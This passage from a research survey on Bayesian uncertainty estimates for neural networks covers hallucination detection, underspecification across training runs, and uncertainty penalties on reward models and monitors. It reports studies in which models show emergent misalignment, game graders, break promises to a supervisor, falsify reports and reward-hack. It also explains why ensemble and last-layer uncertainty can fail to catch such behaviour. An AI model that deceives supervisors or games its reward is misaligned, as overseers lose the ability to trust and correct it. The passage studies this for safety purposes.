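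Grünefeld and colleagues tested whether their epistemic score could tell right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Averaged over four language models, the score had an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.69 and 0.55. The best score on TruthfulQA, 0.63, came from adding the epistemic score to an aleatoric one. They conclude that a model can make a factual error even when plausible settings of its weights agree. This is a problem for whole-network posteriors as well as last-layer ones, although their approximation is crude.

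### Confidence in a whole output

Posterior samples can also change the order in which a model generates text. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) studies models that start from a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step. These models usually start with the blanks where their predictions are most confident. Jiang and Park instead averaged the predictions of several posterior samples and started with the blanks where the average had the lowest entropy.

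The posterior covers untrained adapters. One of the two matrices in each adapter is zero, so changing the other has no effect on the output, and the curvature for that other matrix is exactly zero. As in the LLaMA experiment, its weights keep their prior variance, and the data affect the posterior only for the matrix that starts at zero.

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the posterior reduced calibration error for whole answers from 0.292 to 0.163, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.6% to 56.7%. The Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and a result of 0 or 1, improved from 0.319 to 0.256, but a constant confidence of 56.7% would have scored better, at 0.245. The same posterior also reduced calibration error on HumanEval, a second set of programming problems, but a constant confidence would again have had a better Brier score (0.247 against 0.278).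 So the gains on both tasks may come only from lower overall confidence.

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the posterior scored 0.170, better than the 0.178 from a constant confidence (lower is better). Using the plain model's entropy to fill blanks, without any posterior, scored 0.164.

Making more layers uncertain did not consistently help. With adapters in only the last transformer layer, one setting reached 58.4% accuracy on MBPP with a calibration error of 0.147, both better than the main result. Jiang and Park also caution that good calibration for a whole answer doesn't show that every sentence in its reasoning is correct.

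### Filtering generated images

Last-layer Laplace has worked well in image generation. A diffusion model for images starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Some of the results contain obvious faults, and Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, used a last-layer posterior to find them:

1. Generate an image from some starting noise with the trained model.
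2. Draw five settings of the last layer from a diagonal Laplace posterior, and generate an image from the same noise with each.
3. Convert all six images into feature vectors with CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions.
4. Score the image by how much the six vectors differ.

One experiment used UViT, a model trained on ImageNet, to generate 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The main measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Precision is the percentage of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the percentage of real images that resemble generated ones.

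| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Jazbec and colleagues' uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 |

BayesDiff is an earlier method with the same kind of last-layer posterior. It draws new weights at every step and measures uncertainty in the pixels, so it mostly flagged images with cluttered backgrounds. When Jazbec and colleagues measured their own method's uncertainty in pixels, it had the same problem. The way they compared images therefore mattered a great deal, just as grouping answers by meaning matters for text.

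The realism and rarity scores measure how far an image lies from real images in a feature space, without using a posterior. Both gave higher precision than the posterior did, and on another diffusion model, ADM, they also had slightly better FID (9.76 and 10.09, compared with 10.14). Posterior uncertainty still helped when combined with realism, as filtering UViT's images by both lowered FID to 7.60.

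The method needs 250 runs of the network per image, on top of the 50 that generate it. With a single posterior sample and half as many steps, it needs only 25 extra runs, and on ADM it still reached an FID of 10.36, compared with 11.31 for a random selection.

A likely reason for the success is that a diffusion model passes its last layer's output back through the whole network at each step. A small change in the last layer therefore alters the features at every later step, and the effect can grow. A language model also takes its own output as input, but only as whole tokens, so a change too small to alter a token has no effect on later steps.

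The filter reduces variety. It removes more images of some kinds of object because they get higher uncertainty, and the images it keeps look like standard examples of their class. It also isn't clear how much the posterior's shape contributes. Jazbec and colleagues could test this by adding the same amount of plain random noise to the last layer. The method finds malformed pictures, which is a different task from finding false statements.

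### Semantic entropy and trained probes

Most recent work on detecting false answers does not use a posterior. Common tools include semantic entropy and probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden activations as input and are trained on answers labeled right or wrong. By contrast, the variance of a last-layer regression posterior does not depend on the labels once the noise level is fixed.

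Studies disagree about which of the two works better. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, found that a probe beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA for all four models they tried. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports the reverse for a smaller model and two other probes. In an audit of two small models, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy came last of four detectors on one and first on the other. These are AUROCs on TriviaQA:

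| Source | Model | Semantic entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Average of four | 0.55 | Model's verdict on its own answer: 0.69 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | Probe: 0.88 |
| Dakhmouche and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | Probe: 0.90 |
| *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | Two probes: 0.72 and 0.81 |
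| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | Comparison of short word sequences: 0.84 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?* | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | Comparison of short word sequences: 0.87 |

Scores for semantic entropy alone range from 0.55 to 0.89, so a score from one paper is a poor baseline for a method in another. The prompts and marking must also differ a lot, because Llama 3.2 3B answered 64% of the questions correctly in one study and 6% in the audit. The audit used 200 questions per model, so Llama gave only 12 correct answers. The audit's 95% interval for semantic entropy on that model runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

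The probes' advantage is clearer in long answers, which contain many claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that check each name or other entity as the model writes it. On long factual answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.72 for two models. Probes trained together with adapters did better than semantic entropy on both models, and had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on three others.

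Even so, when these probes wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities, they caught only about two thirds of the invented ones. If 50 of 1,000 entities are invented, the probes would catch about 33 of them and wrongly flag 95 correct ones.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 for probes on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, where methods based on repeated sampling performed at chance. A probe can learn any feature that separates true from false answers in its training set, including length or style. A near-perfect score may therefore reflect how the benchmark was built.

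If every sample gives the same wrong year for the bridge, semantic entropy is zero, and drawing more samples does not fix this. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to address the problem in *Semantic Energy* by using the raw logits, whose overall size the softmax discards. They report better detection than with semantic entropy. A probe might catch a repeated error if the hidden activations differ when the model is wrong, but it needs labelled examples of such errors.

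### Posteriors and semantic entropy on the same task

Manchingal and colleagues compare an adapter posterior with semantic entropy directly. The table gives AUROCs for flagging the errors of Gemma-2-9B. In CoQA, the model answers questions in a conversation about a passage. "Closed book" means that the model has to answer from memory:

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA closed book |
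|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, entropy of first answer token | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.729 |
| Base model, semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.723 |
| Laplace-LoRA (Kronecker) | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.792 |
| Five adapters, entropy of average | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.777 |
| Five adapters, mutual information | 0.723 | 0.787 | 0.706 |
| Five adapters, lowest probability for the answer | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 |

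Laplace-LoRA beat semantic entropy on all three tests, but the comparison favours it. Its adapter was trained on examples of each task, while semantic entropy used the base model without fine-tuning. The two methods were also applied to different sets of answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from fine-tuning rather than the posterior.

For the five adapters, the entropy of the average and the mutual information are easier to compare because the adapters and answers are the same. Mutual information, which measures only how much the adapters disagree, was worse than the entropy of the average at flagging false answers on all three tests. But when Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with the wrong one, mutual information was better at detecting the change, scoring 0.854 against 0.830 on CoQA and 0.723 against 0.683 on TriviaQA. Disagreement between plausible models seems to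 be a better sign that an input is unusual than that an answer is false. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty, also stresses that the choice of measure can change which method appears to estimate epistemic uncertainty best.

Dakhmouche and colleagues come closest to combining a Bayesian linear layer with a probe. They use Bayesian regressions to predict each layer's activations from the layer before, separately for questions the model got right and wrong. A classifier then assesses a new answer by how well each regression fits it. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, its best AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.8119, compared with 0.8112 for a probe on the raw activations and 0.8089 for the model's own top probability. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.8291, 0.8289 and 0.6498. Nearly all the improvement over top probability came from using the hidden activations rather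 than from the Bayesian regressions.

None of these studies tests a last-layer posterior on false answers, and we found no published comparison with semantic entropy or probes on the same answers. The $r/n$ formula suggests that a posterior over a probe's weights would be more promising. Under the same assumptions, a probe that takes 4,096 activations as input and is trained on 10,000 labelled answers has an average variance of about 0.41, a billion times that of the language model's last layer. The posterior could therefore show where the probe has too few labelled examples to support a verdict.

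## Different solutions that fit the same training data

Most of the posteriors discussed so far are built around one trained network and describe how far its weights could move while still fitting the training data. They may miss the other solutions that separate training runs can find, a problem the background section introduced as underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar scores on held-out data of the same kind. Ordinary testing cannot tell these models apart, so which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed.

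Underspecification differs from a structural failure, in which a model fits the training data best by learning the wrong rule. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around some skin lesions that they judged cancerous. A classifier trained on those photographs scores best by using the ink, so we would expect every run to learn to use it. Disagreement between runs can therefore reveal underspecification but not a failure that all the runs share.

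### A hundred runs of one language model

The clearest case in language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

They then tested the models on pairs of sentences in which the second reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Every row of the table except the first covers such pairs. Guessing would score 50% on them.

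| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out pairs (MNLI) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy over all five kinds of misleading pair ranged from 5% to 55%. The ordinary scores were all within 1.2 points of each other, so they did not reveal this variation.

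In the last row, every run wrongly treated "The student was stopped by the doctor" as implying "The student stopped the doctor", so an ensemble of these models would agree on the wrong answer. All 100 runs were also wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary pairs, about a third of the errors that a typical run made.

The behaviour of models larger than BERT can also depend on the seed. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights, and only two showed it consistently across seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with one billion weights got a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed.

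The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints from one model's pretraining more misaligned and others slightly safer.

### Which posteriors contain the rival

Whether an uncertainty estimate can warn about a rival solution depends on whether its posterior includes that solution. The case for separate training runs has five steps:

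1. Some rival solutions lie far apart in weight space, with worse networks between them.
2. A Gaussian around one solution covers only nearby weights.
3. Samples from it therefore all behave in roughly the same way, even where the rival would behave differently.
4. Separate training runs can reach both solutions, so their disagreement can reveal the choice.
5. Runs that start from one pretrained model still share whatever pretraining fixed.

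A model with a single weight illustrates the first four steps. Its output for an input $(a,b)$ is $w^2a + wb$. Twenty training examples all have $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and a target of 1. With unit noise and a very wide prior, the loss is

$$10\,(1-w^2)^2,$$

which is zero at both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. On a new input with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, these solutions predict 1 and −1.

The curvature at $w = 1$ is 80, so a Laplace approximation there has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{80}$, or 0.11. It predicts 1 ± 0.11, which puts the other solution, $w = -1$, 18 standard deviations away. The exact posterior gives both solutions equal weight if the prior is symmetric around zero. If each training run is equally likely to find either solution, five independent runs will find both with probability 15/16.

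A wider Gaussian does not solve the problem, because its density still falls along any straight line from the centre. It therefore gives $w = 0$ more density than $w = -1$, even though at $w = 0$ the model outputs zero for every input and fits the training data badly.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested whether the 100 BERT models are separated like this. They took the five best and five worst models on the word-overlap test and measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of each pair. The loss on ordinary data rose between models from different groups but stayed low between models from the same group. Across all 100 models, they found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to syntax, while those in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. This supports steps 1 and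 2 for these models.

Step 3 holds only partly. Averaging the weights of two word-overlap models gave a much lower loss on the misleading sentences than either model alone, although accuracy did not always improve. A local posterior can therefore contain variants that rely less on word overlap. The clusters also scored differently on ordinary held-out data, so those scores gave some information about which solution a run had found.

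The rival solution might use features the network already has, in which case a last-layer posterior could represent it. In the Waterbirds experiments, retraining only the last layer was enough to change which cue the network used. Juneja and colleagues changed all the weights together, so their results do not show whether changing the last layer alone could turn a word-overlap model into a syntactic one.

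The BERT runs support step 4, but separate runs do not always reach different solutions. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model stayed in a single connected region. A small ensemble can also miss an uncommon solution. If one run in twenty reaches it, an ensemble of five will miss it 77% of the time.

The evidence for step 5 is less direct. The errors that all 100 BERT models shared could come from either the pretrained weights or the fine-tuning data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to reach different solutions by changing the learning schedule, which produced no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could also predict alignment scores after it, which suggests that the starting model partly determined the outcome. McCoy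 and colleagues conjecture that repeating BERT's pretraining would make the runs vary more. The next section covers reward-model ensembles that use different pretraining seeds.

| Method | Rivals it can contain | What all its samples share |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer posterior | Other weightings of the same features | All earlier layers |
| Posterior over one adapter | Variants of one fine-tuned solution | The pretrained weights |
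| Gaussian over all weights | Nearby changes in any layer | The region around one solution |
| Separate fine-tuning runs | Distant fine-tuned solutions | The pretrained starting point |
| Separate pretraining runs | Distant solutions from pretraining too | The training data and architecture |

Gillis and Trappenberg give the same reason for rating deep ensembles so highly: their members can be separate solutions.

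### Adding a posterior to each ensemble member

If separate runs cover distant solutions and a Gaussian covers nearby ones, combining them should be better than using either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this by training 30 networks for each task and combining them into ensembles of up to 20. They compared plain ensembles with ensembles in which each member had its own posterior. These are the results for last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-100:

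| Networks | Negative log-likelihood: plain | With Laplace | Calibration error: plain | With Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.066 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.019 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.034 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.049 | 0.082 |

The posterior lowered a single network's loss by 0.025, while adding a second network lowered it by 0.137. With five or more networks, the posterior made both measures worse. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. On a sentiment task, the posterior left the loss unchanged to three decimals at every ensemble size. The sentiment models were small BERTs without pretraining, so that result is weak evidence about fine-tuned language models.

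Most of the harm seems to come from too much uncertainty. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each network's posterior separately. Averaging several networks then lowers confidence further, which can leave the ensemble underconfident. Shrinking all the covariances by a common factor improved the likelihood in nearly every case they tried. Drawing more than 200 samples did not improve the scores.

Ensembles of ten or more networks flagged unfamiliar inputs slightly better when their members had last-layer Laplace posteriors, but their probabilities on familiar inputs were worse. Last-layer Laplace is therefore most useful to someone who has the compute for only one or two networks.

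### Disagreement in larger models

An ensemble reveals rival solutions only where its members disagree, and there is some evidence that disagreement shrinks as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each network gives an answer a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, depending on its seed. The table shows what happens on average when each member of a large ensemble is the average of several such networks:

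| Networks averaged in each member | Total uncertainty (bits) | Disagreement between members (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The overall prediction is 0.5 in every row, so the total uncertainty doesn't change. Averaging only moves it from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part. As each member averages more networks, the disagreement between members approaches zero.

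Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network acts like an average of several networks, because its layers combine many units that could have given different answers. This is consistent with theory showing that, under suitable conditions, infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any random start. In an experiment on handwritten digits, wider networks in an ensemble disagreed less with each other on both familiar and unfamiliar images, at similar accuracy.

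Less disagreement did not always worsen the ranking of unfamiliar images. The wider digit networks were slightly better at telling digits from clothes, but the ranking got modestly worse when Kirsch grouped 24 CIFAR-10 networks into larger and larger members. A fixed alarm threshold would fail in either case. In the table above, a threshold of 0.2 bits would trigger an alarm for members made of one or two networks but not for members made of four, although the overall prediction is identical.

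Kirsch also split a wide digit-classification network into ten subnetworks, which recovered much of the lost disagreement. But the subnetworks' combined entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. He acknowledges that the results are consistent with his hypothesis but do not prove it, and he did not test language models.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models pretrained from different seeds. Late in training, predictions converged again among larger models but not among smaller ones. They converged less on rare tokens and content words than on common tokens and function words, so they may still differ on factual content. *PolyPythias* (2025) found that language modelling was largely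 stable across ten seeds at each of five model sizes, with some exceptions.

Larger models can also vary more between fine-tuning runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase dataset. After correction for the test set's limited size, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one.

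### Errors that every plausible model shares

Even a perfect posterior over all the weights, covering every rival solution, would miss some errors. One cause is consistently wrong labels, since more data with the same error narrows the posterior around the wrong value. Suppose the correct target for every zebra in the two-feature regression example is 0, but a faulty instrument recorded 1. With a hundred examples, the posterior predicts 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, which puts the correct value about ten standard deviations away. With 10,000 examples, the gap grows to about a hundred standard deviations.

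Some of the errors that the 100 BERT models shared may be of this kind. McCoy and colleagues point to a pair in which the second sentence attributes a figure to a report that the first does not mention. The pair is still labeled as one in which the second sentence follows from the first. A model that predicts a different label counts as wrong, and training on many such labels would teach it to predict them.

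A second cause is that none of the candidate models is right. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates, so the posterior doesn't account for the possibility that they are all wrong. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$, but every candidate is a straight line. With 10,000 training inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best line is flat at 1/3, while the true value at $x = 0$ is 0. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the posterior standard deviation at $x = 0$ is 0.01, so the error there is about 33 times the reported uncertainty.

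The hypotheses a posterior leaves out depend on the method. A last-layer posterior leaves out every solution that needs different features, and a posterior over more weights may restore them. Wrong labels are harder to fix. The model could include an unknown instrument error, but estimating its size would require correct labels from another source, not just readings from the same instrument.

### Two aims with the same rewards

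Training can also leave a model's goal undetermined. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that pursues whatever the grader rewards acts just like one that pursues what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these aims in versions of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI:

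1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one behaviour and company leaders who want the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured whose preference each followed.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The table shows how often two versions from the same training run, neither with any safety training, broke the promise.

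| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before the late version saw any documents, its rate was already close to 87%, so its honesty depended on being told that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

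Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some. To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

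Low variance in the output layer would not reveal which aim a model had learned. Suppose the earlier layers compute one feature, which is 1 if keeping a promise serves the model's aim and −1 if breaking it does. The last layer multiplies this feature by a weight to score honesty. In a hundred training examples, the developers and the grader both favour honesty, so the feature is 1 and the target is 1 whichever aim the model has. When the grader starts to reward broken promises, the two models come apart:

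| Aim | Feature | Score for honesty | Last-layer variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers want | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| What the grader rewards | −1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The last-layer posterior gives both models the same variance, even though one keeps its promise and the other breaks it. The models differ in how their earlier layers compute the feature, and a last-layer posterior treats that computation as known. If the features represented each party's wishes separately, the variance could rise when those wishes conflict, as it does when the bird and background cues conflict in Waterbirds. The higher variance would indicate a conflict, but not whose wishes the model would follow.

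Separate training runs might disagree in such a conflict if some learned one aim and some the other. Højmark and colleagues studied a single run, so their results do not show how much the aim depends on the seed. If longer training pushes every run towards satisfying the grader, all members of an ensemble would break the promise, and their agreement would make the estimated uncertainty low.

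## Uncertainty estimates on reward models and monitors

Developers can use an uncertainty estimate in two ways when they oversee a model. During training, they can lower a reward model's scores for outputs whose scores are uncertain, so that those outputs are reinforced less. After training, they can run a monitor that needs little compute on every output and send those with uncertain scores to a stronger model or a person. Most reward models and many monitors end in a linear layer with one output, so a last-layer posterior is easy to add.

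### Lowering an uncertain score

A reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first reply is the logistic function of the first reply's reward minus the second's. When developers train a language model to earn high rewards, the scores can keep rising after the replies have started to get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), the trained model is asked for a company that gives back to the community and repeats phrases about ensuring compliance and quality. The reward model scores this reply 7.1, while a larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, scores it −0.9.

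The penalised reward for a prompt and reply $x$ with features $\phi$ is

$$r(x) - \beta\sqrt{\phi^\top S\,\phi},$$

where the square root is the last-layer standard deviation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Maximizing expected quality requires only the posterior mean of the reward, so Bayes' rule alone gives no reason to penalize variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that one Bayesian reading of the training objective even raises the reward of uncertain outputs. The paper derives a penalty by letting an imaginary adversary shift the reward distribution, with larger shifts discouraged more strongly, so the penalty protects against errors in the posterior.

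For a Gaussian reward with variance $v$, Hahami and colleagues use the penalised reward $r - v/(2\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the strength of the term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. The formula fixes the weight of the penalty, so the size of the variance matters a great deal. With $\kappa = 0.01$, a realistic value, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 12.5 points. If a poor choice of prior precision makes the variance four times too large, the penalty rises to 50. They therefore call calibration essential when the formula sets the weight.

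They also point out that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. The variance of a last-layer posterior comes from a formula, so it has no such sampling error.

### Why optimisation is a harder test than random error

Suppose a developer generates three replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The numbers are invented, and $\beta$ is 2:

| Reply | True quality | Reward | Standard deviation | Penalised reward |
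|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and correct | 5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| B: strange repetition | 1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C: fluent, flattering and wrong | 2 | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty, the developer picks B. With the penalty, the developer rejects B but picks C, whose score is too high and whose variance is low. No value of $\beta$ would make A win, because C has both a higher score and a smaller standard deviation than A.

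Replies like C may be too rare to show up in an ordinary test. If one reply in 10,000 is like this, a random sample of ten has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a search over 12,500 has a 71% chance of finding at least one. The search selects that reply if it has the highest penalised reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that choosing the best of many replies is vulnerable when the reward model is accurate only on typical ones. An uncertainty estimate can therefore rank errors well on random replies and still fail on the replies that a search selects.

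A penalty can also fail when a model exaggerates a familiar feature. Suppose the reward model gives 0.5 points per unit of length, and the standard deviation of that weight is 0.01. Subtracting $\beta = 2$ standard deviations gives a reply of length $L$ a score of $0.5L - 0.02L$, so a longer reply always scores higher. Subtracting twice the variance instead gives $0.5L - 0.0002L^2$, which starts to fall only beyond 1,250 units. Normalisation in transformers limits how large a feature can get, but the penalised reward can still rise up to that limit.

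### Penalties from last-layer features and from adapters

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test of the last-layer penalty in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text produces features that generalise, while the final weights depend entirely on the preference data. The final weights should then be the main source of error when replies drift away from those data. Feature collapse would break this assumption.

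They first checked whether the uncertainty rises when the reward is wrong. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the trained model and its reward model each had seven billion parameters. During training, the gap between the two reward models widened and the last-layer uncertainty increased with it. An ensemble of three smaller reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries. Both the gap and the uncertainty grew with the number of training steps, so part of their correlation may just reflect time. Comparing replies from the same step would be a stricter test.

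Their method, AdvPO, penalises the average reply instead of each reply separately. Among the plausible settings of the final weights, it finds the one that scores the model's replies lowest relative to a set of reference replies, then trains against that setting. The penalty is $b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$, where $g$ is the difference between the average features of the model's replies and those of the reference replies, $b$ sets the penalty's strength, and $M$ summarises the training features. For example, suppose two of the model's replies have features $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A separate penalty would lower the scores of both, since each is uncertain. In AdvPO their uncertainties cancel in the average, because any error in the weights that overrates one reply underrates the other by the same amount.

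In a second experiment with real human preferences, people and GPT-4 compared the resulting replies. The table gives the percentage of wins and losses for the first method in each row, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins–losses | Summaries: wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate last-layer penalty against no penalty | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Separate last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
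| AdvPO against no penalty | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against no penalty, with reference replies | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

The first row is the closest test of the penalised reward above, and the penalty helped on both tasks. AdvPO's largest lead, 57 points over training without a penalty on summaries, is harder to attribute to uncertainty, because it shrank to 16 points when the training without a penalty also used reference replies. The ensemble comparison is also uneven, because the ensemble's three models had three billion weights each, while the last-layer method used a model with seven billion.

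AdvPO also mismeasures what the reward model has learned. It builds its uncertainty matrix by summing over the features of individual replies, but a preference depends only on the difference between two replies. Suppose both replies in each of a hundred pairs are polite, so a politeness feature is 1 in all 200 replies. The feature cancels in every comparison, so the data give no information about its weight. With unit prior precision, AdvPO's matrix nevertheless gives that weight a variance of 1/201. A Laplace approximation built from the differences would leave the variance at its prior value of 1.

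Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change which replies are preferred, so two reward models can disagree on every score and still agree on every ranking. Xu, Lu and colleagues therefore model the difference in reward between two replies directly.

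Yang and colleagues instead used Laplace-LoRA to put a posterior over the reward model's adapters. They trained a reward model with 70 million weights on the preferences of one with seven billion, then sampled 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts to estimate the result of choosing the best of $n$. Without an uncertainty penalty, the larger model's score for the chosen reply eventually fell as $n$ grew. The penalty reduced this decline, and adding it to an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. Penalties based on the standard deviation and on the variance performed about equally well.

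This result supports using adapter posteriors under heavy search, but the reward model was tiny and the experiment didn't include a last-layer posterior for comparison. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which last-layer ensembles gave limited gains when choosing the best of $n$, while adapter ensembles did about as well as whole-model ensembles.

### Hacks that every ensemble member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested whether more varied reward models would help. They pretrained a language model from five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary preference data but disagreed much more about the replies that optimisation produced, especially when their pretraining seeds differed. This is underspecification in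 the sense of the previous section.

On a summarization task, each kind of reward model selected the best of many candidate summaries. A larger reward model then compared these selections with ordinary outputs from the same language model. It scored the selected summary higher 90% of the time for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for single models.

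Most of this gain seems to come from averaging rather than from penalizing disagreement. The plain mean usually matched or nearly matched every other rule, including the mean minus the standard deviation. More conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller models on summaries.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not stop reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. Summaries roughly doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when rewarded for factual consistency. In each case, all the members of the ensemble rewarded the change.

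A last-layer penalty would probably not have stopped the model from producing too many lists, because lists are a familiar kind of reply. The reward models learned from about 44,000 replies, of which about 3,500 were lists. If one feature marks a list, the variance formula with unit noise gives its weight a standard deviation of about 0.017. Eisenstein and colleagues criticize methods such as AdvPO more broadly for covering uncertainty from having few preference pairs but ignoring uncertainty in the pretrained features.

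### Newer tests of reward models

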